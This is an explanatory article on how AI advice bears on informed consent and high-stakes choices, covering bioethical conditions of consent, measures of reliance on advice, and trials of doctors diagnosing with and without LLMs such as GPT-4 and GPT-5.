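# How AI Advice Affects Informed Consent and High-Stakes Decisions

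## What makes a serious choice informed and free, and where does an AI adviser enter?

Informed consent is permission from a person who has the capacity to decide, has heard the relevant facts, understands them and chooses freely. Doctors ask for it before surgery, and researchers before they enrol a volunteer in a study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* recounts that ancient Greek physicians were told to conceal most things from their patients. The idea that patients should control their own care became dominant only during the twentieth century. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi medical experiments, made voluntary consent essential in research.

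An AI adviser is any AI system that gives a person a prediction, recommendation or explanation but leaves the decision to that person. Examples include hospital risk scores and chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained to produce text. Informed consent developed around two people, one who knew more and one who had to live with the result. An AI adviser adds another influence on the decision, sometimes visible to the person choosing and sometimes not.

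### The conditions of valid consent

Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, distinguished two meanings of "informed consent". In the first, a patient intentionally authorises a professional to carry out a treatment, with a substantial understanding of it and without being substantially controlled by anyone else. In the second, consent meets whatever requirements a hospital or legislature has set, such as a witness, a minimum age or a waiting period. Their example is Carol, a nineteen-year-old who has expected for years that her twin might need one of her kidneys. After a car accident she gives it, fully aware of what she is doing, in a state where nobody under twenty-one may consent to surgery. She has given informed consent in the first sense, but it is not legally effective. The reverse also happens, probably more often, when the paperwork is in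 order but the patient has little idea what the surgeon will do.

On this account, authorising also requires patients to use their own authority and take on some of the responsibility. A patient who only submits to a doctor's orders, much as a child submits to a headteacher's punishment, has not given permission.

Bioethicists usually break valid consent into four conditions. One is capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. Beauchamp and Childress argue in *Respect for Autonomy*, a chapter of their textbook on biomedical ethics, that this ability is relative to the task. A man who can no longer manage his bank account may still be able to decide whether to join a medical study, and some patients lose and regain the ability from hour to hour.

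Disclosure means telling the person the facts that bear on the choice, such as risks, benefits and alternatives. A surgeon who describes a bad prognosis in jargon the patient can't understand has not disclosed it. *Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995) limits the duty to material risks, those a reasonable patient needs to understand in order to choose among the alternatives. Courts have also used an older standard, which required what doctors customarily mention, and the most demanding standard, which requires whatever the particular patient would find relevant given their own aims.

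Understanding is a separate condition from disclosure because people often fail to take in what they are told. A volunteer may read that some participants in a trial will get a placebo and still assume that she will get the real drug. Understanding can also exist without disclosure. A surgeon who needs an operation she performs every week may learn nothing from the consent talk. Faden and Beauchamp conclude from cases like hers that disclosure is a means to informed consent, not part of its meaning.

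A choice is voluntary when it is free of coercion and manipulation. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving a person, bypassing their reasoning or exploiting its weaknesses. A man who gives up a kidney because his family has threatened him does not choose voluntarily, even if the surgeon has done nothing wrong. Advice and persuasion, by contrast, can influence a choice and still leave it free. The hard cases involve authority. Beauchamp and Childress describe a woman with a bad disc who wants to go back to the brace that helped her before. The only surgeon in the city who can treat her presses for an operation and asks her to sign a consent form, and she cannot bring herself to refuse. Beauchamp and Childress treat this as a temporary lapse of competence, but it could as easily count as a failure of voluntariness, so the four conditions can overlap in practice.

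Understanding and freedom from control both come in degrees. Beauchamp and Childress ask for a substantial amount of each, since hardly any choice would pass a test of complete understanding and no outside influence. An AI adviser can therefore sway a patient without invalidating their consent. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, the source of a proposal doesn't matter provided the patient autonomously authorises it, so they can validly consent to a treatment plan drafted by software.

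Philosophers still disagree about how much a patient must understand. Several discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy think a fair opportunity to understand is enough, so consent is valid even if the patient ignored the doctor's clear explanation. Beauchamp and Childress are stricter. They think a patient who signs a form without reading it may have authorised her doctor to proceed, as an act of trust, but has not authorised the procedure itself, because she lacks material information about it. The opportunity view seems right about when to blame the doctor. It is less convincing about whether the patient made the choice, and it conflicts with the common intuition that a doctor who notices a serious misunderstanding should try again. The dispute matters for AI because a chatbot can give a patient an excellent opportunity to understand something, and the patient may still not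 use it.

Patients may also let someone else decide. Beauchamp and Childress argue that patients have a right to choose but no duty to do so, so a patient who asks her family to decide has exercised her autonomy. That reasoning doesn't obviously rule out handing the decision to an AI system, though she would presumably need some idea of what the system is and what she is trusting it to decide.

### A good outcome, a good decision and a valid consent

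The outcome of a choice is an unreliable measure of how well it was made, because people decide without knowing the result, and luck can make a careful choice end badly or a careless one end well. People still tend to judge choices by their outcomes. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) gives the example of a company that rates its hiring decisions by how well the new employees perform and ignores whether managers chose thoughtfully or fairly.

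Knee replacement is a clear example because it is a preference-sensitive decision, one with more than one reasonable option, where the best option depends on what the person values. Scans alone cannot determine which option is best. *Decision quality instrument for treatment of hip and knee osteoarthritis* explains that doctors also have to find out how much the symptoms bother the patient and what the patient hopes for and fears. Specialists in patient decision aids therefore define the quality of such a decision as how well the chosen option fits what matters most to an informed patient.

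Take Frank, an invented retired postman with a badly worn knee, and let his story run three ways.

- His surgeon tells him, falsely, that the joint will collapse within weeks unless he signs today. Frank panics and signs. The operation goes beautifully and he walks without pain for the first time in years. The outcome is good, but Frank did no real reasoning, and the deception ruins his consent.
- Frank studies the odds, thinks hard about what he wants from his remaining active years and settles on a replacement. He has told only his wife. Before he can tell the hospital, he goes under anaesthetic for a keyhole examination, and the surgeon sees the state of the joint and replaces it there and then. An infection follows. Frank had decided well and had authorised nothing beyond the examination.
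- Frank hears the risks and alternatives, understands them, comes under no pressure and agrees to surgery. His reason is that a neighbour's operation went well. What he cares about most is looking after his ill wife, and he never asks himself how he will do that during months of recovery. A year later the knee still aches. He reasoned poorly and got a poor result, and his consent was valid throughout.

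Researchers can measure part of what makes a choice informed and free. The trial in *Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement* scored separately whether patients knew the facts (more than 60% on a five-item test) and whether they received the treatment they preferred. A patient could meet one criterion without meeting the other. Neither score measures whether anyone pressured the patient, so even a perfect result would leave open whether the consent was valid.

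AI advice can improve one of the three things while worsening another or leaving it unchanged. An accurate prediction might get Frank a better knee while he understands less about why he is having the operation. A patient, well-informed chatbot might help him think clearly without changing how his knee heals.

### Where an AI adviser enters

Often the AI advises the professional, and the patient never uses it. Suppose Frank's surgeon uses software that estimates how much relief a new knee would bring him. Predictive tools for this decision exist, including the one in *Predictive Tool Use and Willingness for Surgery in Patients With Knee Osteoarthritis*. The estimate may affect whether the surgeon raises the operation, what odds she quotes and how strongly she recommends it. Beauchamp and Faden list the professional's recommendation as an element of informed consent, separate from disclosure,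 and require the patient to understand both. Software can influence both even if Frank never sees it. If it puts his chance of relief at 90% when the true figure for men like him is nearer 60%, he can understand everything the surgeon says, feel no pressure, and still authorise the operation on a false belief.

That probably doesn't void his consent in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that ethicists accept consent from research volunteers when nobody yet knows a drug's side effects, and relying in good faith on a well-tested tool that turns out to be wrong seems similar. The comparison weakens if the surgeon could easily have checked the number, or if she passed it off as her own judgement.

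Other AI systems advise officials who decide about someone else. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) mentions judicial sentencing and loan applications. A defendant does not consent to a sentence, so the four conditions barely apply. The concerns are whether the judge has really weighed the case and whether the defendant can contest the AI's part in the decision.

People also ask AI directly, with no professional in between. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, which found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health purpose. 25% use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. The total depends on the question's wording, and was 20% when Pew asked in February about getting "medical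 advice" (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* (Kemp) reports Gallup's finding that 18% of Americans who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI tools, or 13 to 14% of all adults. Only 3% of adults had a great deal of confidence in AI's financial expertise. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, classed about 38,000 of some 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026 as requests for guidance on what the person should do in their own life.

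*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) expects people to use AI assistants when making long-term plans or choosing life goals. It warns that the features that make these systems helpful, such as fluent conversation and personalisation, also leave users open to inappropriate influence. The language of consent only partly fits this use, because someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job is not authorising anyone to do anything. It still matters that the person understands the choice and makes it freely, but no professional has a duty to disclose information, and nobody is there to notice if the person is too frightened or confused to decide.

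A narrower use of an LLM is to explain a consent form in plain words and answer questions about it. Forms that list every serious risk can become so long that patients struggle to understand them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a real conflict between disclosure and understanding. The LLM's explanation is meant to help patients understand the form without influencing their choice, but a shorter text may omit the one risk a patient cared about, and an answer to a question can become a recommendation.

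The last use is for patients who lack the capacity to decide. Doctors then look to an advance directive (instructions the patient wrote earlier) or to a proxy, often a relative. The proxy may try to decide as the patient would have, which ethicists call substituted judgement. An AI system might predict that decision from the patient's records or from the choices of similar people. Beauchamp and Childress hold that consent should refer to a person's actual choices or known preferences, and they warn against presuming it from what a rational person would accept. On that view, a prediction can be evidence of what the patient would want, but it cannot be the patient's consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also considers a patient with full capacity who refuses a treatment that a highly reliable algorithm or LLM predicts she would later be glad to have had. If the doctrine of informed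 consent means what its defenders say, the doctor may use the prediction to reopen the conversation but not to override her.

### Relying on advice too much or too little

In all these settings, people can rely on AI advice too much or too little. Over-reliance is accepting the advice when it is wrong, as when a doctor sees a fracture on an X-ray but drops the diagnosis because the software found nothing. Under-reliance is rejecting the advice when it is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice in each case, which is harder than judging how reliable the adviser is overall. A doctor who always follows a 95%-accurate system will do well on average but will over-rely whenever it is wrong.

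These definitions assume that the advice is right or wrong, which is true for a fracture but only partly true for a preference-sensitive decision. Researchers can check the claim that "six in ten patients like you get relief," but nobody can judge "you should have the operation" without knowing what Frank wants. If the software's recommendation is based on the assumption that patients care most about relieving pain, and Frank cares most about being on his feet for his wife this winter, he can over-rely on it even if every figure is correct.

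## How is the influence of AI advice on a decision measured?

The most direct way to find out whether advice changed someone's mind is to get their answer before the advice and again after it. Psychologists did this with human advisers long before LLMs existed. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* credits the method, the judge-advisor experiment, to Sniezek and Buckley. It has three steps:

1. The participant, whom researchers call the judge, studies a case and gives a first answer.
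2. The researchers show the participant some advice and say where it came from, for example an expert, a crowd or an AI system.
3. The participant gives a final answer, and may keep the first one, adopt the advice or settle somewhere in between.

The surgeon treating Frank, the invented postman with the worn knee, first puts his chance of pain relief after a knee replacement at 60%. Software then puts it at 80%, and she settles on 75%. A second look at his scans might have shifted her estimate a little anyway, but the advice probably explains most of the change.

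### One answer or two

In a simpler design, participants see the case and the advice together and answer once. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) prefer this design in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* because it is closer to much real work, where people don't make an independent judgement before they see the software's output. They also point out that people may anchor on their first answer. If so, the two-answer design would understate the influence of advice in ordinary use.

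When people answer only once, after seeing the advice, though, researchers can't tell what each person's initial estimate was. If the surgeon says 75% after seeing the software's 80%, she may have changed her estimate a lot or not at all. Researchers need a comparison group that gets no advice, and even then they learn only the average effect.

Fogliato and colleagues compared the two designs by asking participants to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. One group saw the AI's prediction straight away, and the other saw it only after making their own. Accuracy did not clearly differ between the groups. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* and found that the best attainable scores differed between the groups. The similar accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that the design doesn't matter than it appears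 to be.

A comparison group is also useful when the advice is a conversation with no single recommendation. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) compared donation decisions made after a chat with an LLM, after a chat with a person, and without advice. People preferred the AI's advice, but average donations did not differ across the three groups. When the researchers put the donation question to the LLM directly, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. That result alone might have suggested that its advice would increase donations. The advice may still have influenced individuals, with some giving more and others less.

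### Weight of advice

When the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

For Frank's surgeon, this is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 15/20 = 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean that she adopted it completely.

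*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, participants moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. Even good-sounding advisers got slightly less weight than the participants' own first guesses. The literature search ended in early 2020, so these figures don't show how people treat LLMs. Using the same measure, *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* found that advice from an algorithm got about 0.11 more weight than advice from a crowd, and that the gap widened as the problems became harder.

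The average weight a person gives to advice can hide how they use it. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, give the example of someone who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it outright the other 30%. Their average weight is 0.3, although they never compromise between the advice and their own estimate. To see individual habits, Love and colleagues had 89 people make many estimates of the mix of blue and orange dots on a screen, with recommendations from a machine. Most participants did average their own estimate with the machine's. When a recommendation was far from their own estimate, some trusted it less, and others doubted themselves.

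The formula also works poorly in some ordinary cases. If the software had also recommended 60%, the denominator would be zero and the surgeon's weight undefined, even if the agreement made her much more confident. If she had reacted against the advice and dropped to 50%, her weight would be −0.5. Rounding a negative weight up to 0 would make someone who moved away from the advice look like someone who ignored it. The weight can also be misleading when the first estimate is close to the advice, because a surgeon who goes from 79% to the recommended 80% gets a weight of 1 for moving one point.

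People increasingly have more than one adviser. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) gave 69 people forecasting tasks about running a city, in some rounds with advice from both an organisation's AI and a personal AI. They modelled the final forecast as a weighted average of the participant's first forecast and the two AIs' advice, and about a third of the weight went to the first forecast. In rounds where getting the personal AI's advice took an extra step, some people never tried to get it and others tried and failed. The weight of advice doesn't cover either group, because it only measures how people use advice they have received.

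These measures don't show whether a change was wise. The surgeon's weight of advice is 0.75 whatever the true rate of relief. If 78% of patients like Frank get relief, her revision cut her error from 18 percentage points to 3. If 55% do, it raised her error from 5 points to 20.

There is also no single correct weight. In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, people weigh advice by how precise they believe it to be. The weight on a single adviser is r / (1 + r), where r is the variance of the person's own estimate (its typical squared error) divided by the variance they attribute to the advice. A surgeon who thinks the software's typical error is half of hers has r = 4 and should give it a weight of 0.8. If she has overestimated the software's precision, 0.8 is too high, but the weight measured in an experiment would still be 0.8.

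### Scoring yes-or-no decisions

When a decision has a right answer, researchers can check whether people were right to change or keep their initial answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed two scores for this in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their own answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

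Suppose a doctor decides whether each of 100 X-rays shows a fracture, then sees the software's answer and decides again. When the software's answer matches her first one, she keeps it.

| Who is right at first | X-rays | What the doctor does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | Keeps her answer | 50 |
| Only the AI | 30 | Switches in 24 | 24 |
| Only the doctor | 10 | Switches in 6 | 4 |
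| Neither | 10 | Keeps her answer | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 78 |

Her relative AI reliance is 24/30 = 0.8 and her relative self-reliance is 4/10 = 0.4. She gets 78 X-rays right with advice, up from the 60 she would have got right alone. The software alone would have got 80 right, so the pair does not achieve complementarity, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. She would have got 90 right if she had followed the software only in the disagreements where it was right.

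Both scores are needed to describe how a doctor relies on AI advice. A doctor who always switched to the AI's answer would get a perfect 1 for relative AI reliance but 0 for relative self-reliance, and one who never switched would get the reverse.

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the 60 X-rays on which the doctor's first answer matched the software's, since nobody can tell from her final answer whether she relied on the software or on herself. An older method, which compares only the advice and the final answer, includes them. The software was wrong on 20 X-rays, and the doctor ended up with its wrong answer on 16 of those, so by the older method she seems to over-rely on it 80% of the time. But she had already made the same mistake on 10 of the 16, and switched from a correct answer on only six. The advice may still have done some harm on the other ten, by making her surer of a wrong answer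 or less likely to ask a colleague, which neither method measures.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their scores on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half of the participants also saw which words had influenced the AI. Relative AI reliance was 30% without these explanations and 39% with them, while relative self-reliance hardly changed (72% and 69%). The researchers took this to mean that participants had become better at telling good advice from bad, rather than more willing to agree with the AI in general. The evidence for the increase was borderline (p = 0.05). The researchers had also picked the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half of them, although its usual accuracy was 86%. The AI's advice was therefore no better than chance, and participants were right about 55% of the time on their own, so much of their apparent stubbornness may have been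 reasonable caution.

A single score that combines cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong can mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding plain-language explanations raised an overall appropriate-reliance score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people correctly overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If most of the advice in a study is right, anything that makes people more likely to accept it will raise the combined score, even if they get no better at spotting mistakes.

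### Too much reliance, or reliance in the wrong cases

Relying on AI advice at a sensible overall rate doesn't guarantee good decisions. Schoeffer and colleagues consider someone who follows seven out of ten recommendations from an AI that is right 70% of the time. If the person follows the seven correct recommendations and reverses the three wrong ones, every final decision is right. If the person follows the three wrong ones and four correct ones, and reverses the other three, only 40% of the final decisions are right.

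Guo and colleagues offer a way to separate the two problems, using statistical decision theory. They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. The doctor's is 30 out of 40, or 75%. They then compare her with an imaginary rational decision-maker who has the same information and chooses, X-ray by X-ray, between the doctor's first answer and the software's. This takes four scores:

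- The baseline is the better of always following the software and never following it, here 80.
- The benchmark is the best score from choosing case by case. It is 90 if the X-rays contain enough clues to tell good advice from bad.
- The constrained benchmark is the best score for someone who must follow the software exactly as often as the doctor did. She followed it in 30 disagreements, and the software was right in exactly 30, so this is 90 as well.
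- The doctor's actual score is 78.

The drop from the benchmark to the constrained benchmark is the loss from relying on the software too much or too little overall. For this doctor it is zero. The drop from the constrained benchmark to her actual score is the discrimination loss, which comes from following the software in the wrong cases. It accounts for her entire loss of 12 X-rays. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, which is what combining the two judgements could have added. Here that gap is 10 X-rays, so her discrimination loss is 1.2, meaning she lost more than the whole potential gain from keeping a doctor in the process.

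A hospital could recover two of the 12 by ordering her to follow the software every time. To recover the other ten, the hospital would have to help her recognise when the software is wrong.

If nothing in the X-rays or the software's output distinguishes its correct answers from its wrong ones, the best policy is to follow it every time, and the same 75% reliance level counts as under-reliance. As a rough check, following the software in a random 30 of the 40 disagreements would give 75 correct answers on average, and the doctor got 78. She may have had some sense of when to follow it, though a difference of three X-rays could easily be luck.

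The decision-theoretic approach also weights errors by how much worse the choice was expected to be than the alternative. If the doctor and the software were about equally likely to be right, following the wrong one is a small mistake in judgement, even if the outcome is bad. Simple counts of over-reliance give it the same weight as following advice that was almost certainly wrong.

When Guo and colleagues applied the method to published experiments, it changed the explanation of at least one result. Bansal and colleagues had given people multiple-choice law school admission questions and an AI about as accurate as they were. The pairs beat both the people and the AI alone, but explanations of the AI's answers didn't help, and the researchers suspected over-reliance. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI somewhat too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly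 all of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfectly rational person would have gained little by consulting their own judgement, so the study could hardly have found complementarity.

The benchmark is an estimate. When each case is a different piece of text, researchers never see the same case often enough to know how predictable the AI's errors were. Guo and colleagues mainly used a method that treats the recorded outcomes as fully predictable, which overstates how well the ideal decision-maker would do. They repeated the analysis with a more cautious method and reached the same conclusions.

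### What the studies have in common

Researchers have not settled on one of these approaches. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour, most of them from 2023 to 2025, and found three views of what appropriate reliance is. Ten experiments used the traditional view, which considers only whether the final decision follows good advice and rejects bad advice. Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two used a "dominance" view, which classifies every combination of first answer, advice and final answer by whether the AI's influence was beneficial or detrimental. Two experiments can therefore report different rates of over-reliance even if their participants behaved identically, as with the doctor's 80% and 60%.

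Twenty of the 22 experiments tested novices, mostly online workers, and seven used simulated AI. Nearly half used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. The results are reasonable evidence about how people without training treat advice on unfamiliar problems, but much weaker evidence about how an experienced surgeon or a patient deciding about their own body would treat it.

Most of the tasks also had a known right answer. There are other measures of influence for questions without one, such as DeliberationBench, which concerns shifts in people's opinions.

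*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied personal finance decisions with an AI that sometimes declined to advise. The researchers kept the quality of the advice the same in both groups, so that better advice couldn't explain any difference in how often people accepted it. They never told participants who had been right, since feedback on real financial decisions can take years. Because the advice was always sound, the experiment could detect under-reliance but not over-reliance.

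Trust in an AI is an attitude and reliance on it is behaviour, so asking people how much they trust it, though much easier, doesn't measure how much they rely on it. A tired doctor may follow software she distrusts because she has no time to check it, and another may trust it but still overrule it on a particular X-ray. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people's own ratings of how much they relied on an AI explained about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice, which is too little for the ratings to replace observed behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues found almost identical trust in their two groups (4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale), even though one group took correct advice noticeably more often. In the donation experiment, people who had talked to an LLM and people who had talked to a person differed in how much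 they said the advice had changed their minds, but not in how much they donated.

High trust can't show that reliance was appropriate in any case. Someone may trust an AI because it keeps agreeing with them.

### Measuring whether consent was informed

Reliance scores don't measure whether Frank understood his operation or chose it freely. Researchers assess both with other instruments, most of them older than LLMs.

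Knowledge tests are the most straightforward measure. *The use of large language models* (Gao, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) includes fifteen questions that a cancer doctor wrote about one stroke study, each matched to something that US rules require a consent form to explain. They cover topics such as when a participant may leave the study, the alternatives to joining, and roughly how many patients will enrol. A simple total would give these questions equal credit, although few people would refuse to join because a study had 100 participants instead of 75, so a patient can score well and still miss a fact that would have changed her mind.

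People can also pass a short test by guessing. Someone who guesses every answer on a five-question true-or-false test will get at least four right about 19% of the time. And a patient may know a fact without applying it to herself. For example, a trial volunteer may know that some participants get a placebo but not expect to be one of them.

The Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire is a standard instrument for people who have joined cancer trials. One part tests their knowledge, and in the other they rate how well they understood. Gao and colleagues point out that it doesn't cover the details of a particular trial, so a participant could do well on the general principles of research but know little about the drug she is about to take.

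Because the questionnaire includes both parts, researchers can compare how well people think they understand with how well they score, and the two can differ widely. Joffe and colleagues, who developed it, surveyed 207 people in cancer trials and published the results in 2001. Ninety per cent were satisfied with the consent process and most considered themselves well informed, but 70% did not recognise that the treatment was unproven.

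The gap between how well patients feel they understand and how well they actually do is probably the most important thing to look for in studies of AI and consent. LLMs write fluently and explain patiently, and both qualities could easily make patients feel that they understand, whether or not they do. Gao and colleagues' study illustrates how hard this gap is to measure. Patients rated summaries that GPT-4 had written from consent forms, which measures how clear the summaries seemed. The researchers also had GPT-4 write test questions, but online readers answered them with the form in front of them. This checks whether the questions and answers are sound, but not what a patient remembers and understands when she signs.

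Decisional conflict is a person's reported uncertainty about which option to choose. On the standard questionnaire, people rate how sure, well informed and well supported they feel, and how clear they are about what matters to them. The scores can identify patients who are struggling and need more help, but a low score doesn't prove that a decision was good. Frank, who agreed to surgery because his neighbour's had gone well, would have had very little decisional conflict, and a confident, mistaken chatbot could reassure him just as effectively. A patient who has just learned of a serious risk may feel more torn even though they are now better informed.

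Researchers measure decision regret by asking patients, weeks or months after treatment, whether they made the right decision and would make it again. This matters to patients, but their answers depend heavily on how things turned out. Frank might regret a careful choice if he got an infection, yet be delighted with one based on a lie if the treatment went well. People may also talk themselves into being content with a decision they can't undo.

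Researchers can also check whether the choice matches the person's values. They might have patients rate how much they care about pain relief, avoiding surgery or a quick recovery, and then see whether those who care most about avoiding surgery are the ones who decline it. Of the measures here, this comes closest to capturing what makes a preference-sensitive decision good. But the advice may also change the ratings. If a chatbot persuades Frank that pain relief should matter more to him than being on his feet for his wife, and he then chooses the operation, his choice will match his values. Recording his values before he sees any advice would reveal the change, but not whether the chatbot had helped him think or manipulated him, since people also revise their priorities for good reasons.

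## Do doctors decide better with AI advice, and what happens when it is wrong?

Doctors generally do better on test cases with AI advice than without it, but often worse than the AI does alone. This pattern predates chatbots. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The participants included doctors, students and online workers, and most of the AI systems were not LLMs.

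To compare such different tasks, the researchers expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary). On average, people with AI scored 0.64 higher than people without it, but 0.23 lower than the better of the person or the AI working alone, so the pairs did not achieve complementarity. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a person would gain about six points from the AI, and the pair would finish about two points behind the better of the two.

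In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the result depended on that person knowing when to follow it. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to follow the AI. They cite a team that used the same procedure for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People classified 81% of bird pictures correctly on their own and 90% with the AI. When they had to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. The wider data fit this explanation, since pairs outperformed people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, and fell 0.54 short of the AI when it was better.

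Results also depended on the kind of task. Pairs lost 0.27 on decisions between fixed options, which supplied about 85% of the results, and gained 0.19 on tasks such as writing or making images. The gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation is that creative work includes routine parts that an AI can take over, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision. Diagnosis resembles the decision tasks, and AI is now often better at it than doctors are. The older studies found the largest losses under these conditions.

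Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53, but pairs fell 0.35 short of the better of the person or the AI working alone. The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few of the experiments tested the AI alone. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. People also gained more when the AI gave explanations, which had made no clear difference in the 2024 analysis. The researchers treat both findings as ideas to test, since the experiments differed in many other ways. They also checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand.

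There is less pooled evidence on medicine alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible studies up to June 2025. The two with comparable scores for diagnosis and treatment showed an average gain of 4.9 percentage points. But a new study's result might fall anywhere from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41, so the average is almost no guide to what a particular hospital should expect. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, an analysis of 52 clinical studies of medical AI, found that clinicians working with AI rarely outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone, and that junior clinicians gained more than senior ones.

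### The trials with doctors

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 experiment that randomly assigned 50 US doctors to diagnose cases with or without access to GPT-4, the LLM that then powered ChatGPT. Both groups could use their ordinary resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. The doctors had an hour for up to six cases drawn from real patients. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −4 to 8 points). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

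The researchers got that score from GPT-4 using instructions they had refined in advance, following established advice on how to prompt an LLM, whereas 14 of the 50 doctors had used an LLM at most once before. Some of the gap may therefore reflect skill at using the tool, and the rest presumably comes from doctors who saw a good answer and didn't accept it.

The team's other trial was about management, which means deciding what to test, what to treat and what to leave alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 92 doctors up to five cases that had no single right answer, and scored them against lists of every response that a panel of experts considered reasonable. Doctors scored 43.0% with GPT-4 and 35.7% without it, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, so in this trial the doctors who used it did about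 as well as it did. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, and the researchers think using GPT-4 may have worked as a "time out" to consider the patient's circumstances. But doctors lost no points for wrong answers, and LLMs write at length, so those with GPT-4 may have scored higher just by listing more.

Trials with newer models mostly show larger gains, though the AI alone usually still does better than doctors using it. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 doctors, three-quarters of them kidney specialists. Doctors without AI had the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of cases. Those who answered, saw GPT-5's suggestions and answered again reached 57.5%, and GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%. The control group had no other resources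 to consult, so the trial probably overstates the AI's contribution.

The doctors in the AI group were right in only 25.4% of cases before they saw the suggestions, well below the group that got no AI. They may have put less effort into an answer they expected to revise. GPT-5 therefore appears to add 32 percentage points when their answers before and after are compared, but the fairer comparison between the groups gives 20.

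*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology doctors on exam-style questions. The doctors first answered alone. They then saw the answer from CORA, an LLM-based system that searches medical literature and cites its sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the study had no comparison group, so some of the rise may come from having a second look. The reported figures imply that CORA was right on about 88% of the 192 questions that three doctors had each assessed.

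| Trial | AI | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, management | GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, kidney disease | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Chanda and colleagues, skin disease | CORA | 70.8% | 82.6% | about 88% (subset) |

The scores can't be compared between rows because each trial measured something different. Within each row, doctors with AI scored higher than doctors without it and lower than the AI alone, though in the management trial they nearly matched the AI. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Everett and colleagues with the same ordering (75% for doctors without AI, 82% and 85% for two ways of working with it, and 90% for the AI alone).

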